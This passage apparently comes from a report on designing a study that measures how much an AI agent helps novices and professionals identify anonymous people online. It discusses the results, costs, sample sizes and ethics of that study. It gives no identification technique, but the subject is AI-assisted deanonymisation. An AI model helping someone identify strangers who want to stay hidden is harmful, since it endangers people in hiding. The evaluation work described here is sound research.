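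Professionals gain 22 points at one hour, but the range runs from a small loss to a gain of 47. A sample of twelve is enough to show roughly how well professionals do, but too small to establish that the agent helps them.

Over two hours, novices with the agent give 34 more correct names in 192 attempts than novices without it, but also 8 more wrong ones. For someone who loses four times as much from a wrong name as they gain from a right one, the extra mistakes cancel nearly all of the benefit. Novices with the agent find hardly more people than the agent does alone, so in this example they contribute mainly by reducing the number of mistakes.

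### Cost, small samples and ethics

Human baselines are expensive. Wages in the example come to about $71,000, at $20 an hour for novices, $35 for amateurs and $75 for professionals. Paying each target $100 and adding $10 for each agent run brings the total to roughly $80,000, before bonuses, database subscriptions and the researchers' time. A team with less money could test only novices, with and without the agent, for about $22,000. It would learn nothing about chatbots or professionals, but it could still answer the main question with the same precision. Spreading that $22,000 across every condition would probably leave too few attempts in each to answer any of the study's questions.

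Critics could also object that even the full study is small. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new data, the effect is typically less than half its original size. It also warns that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. The example therefore estimates each group's gain separately and doesn't claim to show which group gains most. Several teams could pool their results if they used the same checkpoints and scoring. Registering the analysis plan in advance would make it harder to present a lucky result as the main finding.

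The ethical objection is harder to answer. The study pays people to practise identifying strangers, and publishing the results may advertise the method. Consent, a ban on contact and secrecy about the agent's design reduce these risks. The volunteers can also learn what their own accounts reveal. But the rules exclude people in hiding, who have the most to lose and may write far more carefully than anyone who volunteers. No ethical version of this experiment can directly measure how well anonymity protects them. Volunteers with small footprints are the closest substitute, but applying their results to people in hiding would still involve guesswork.
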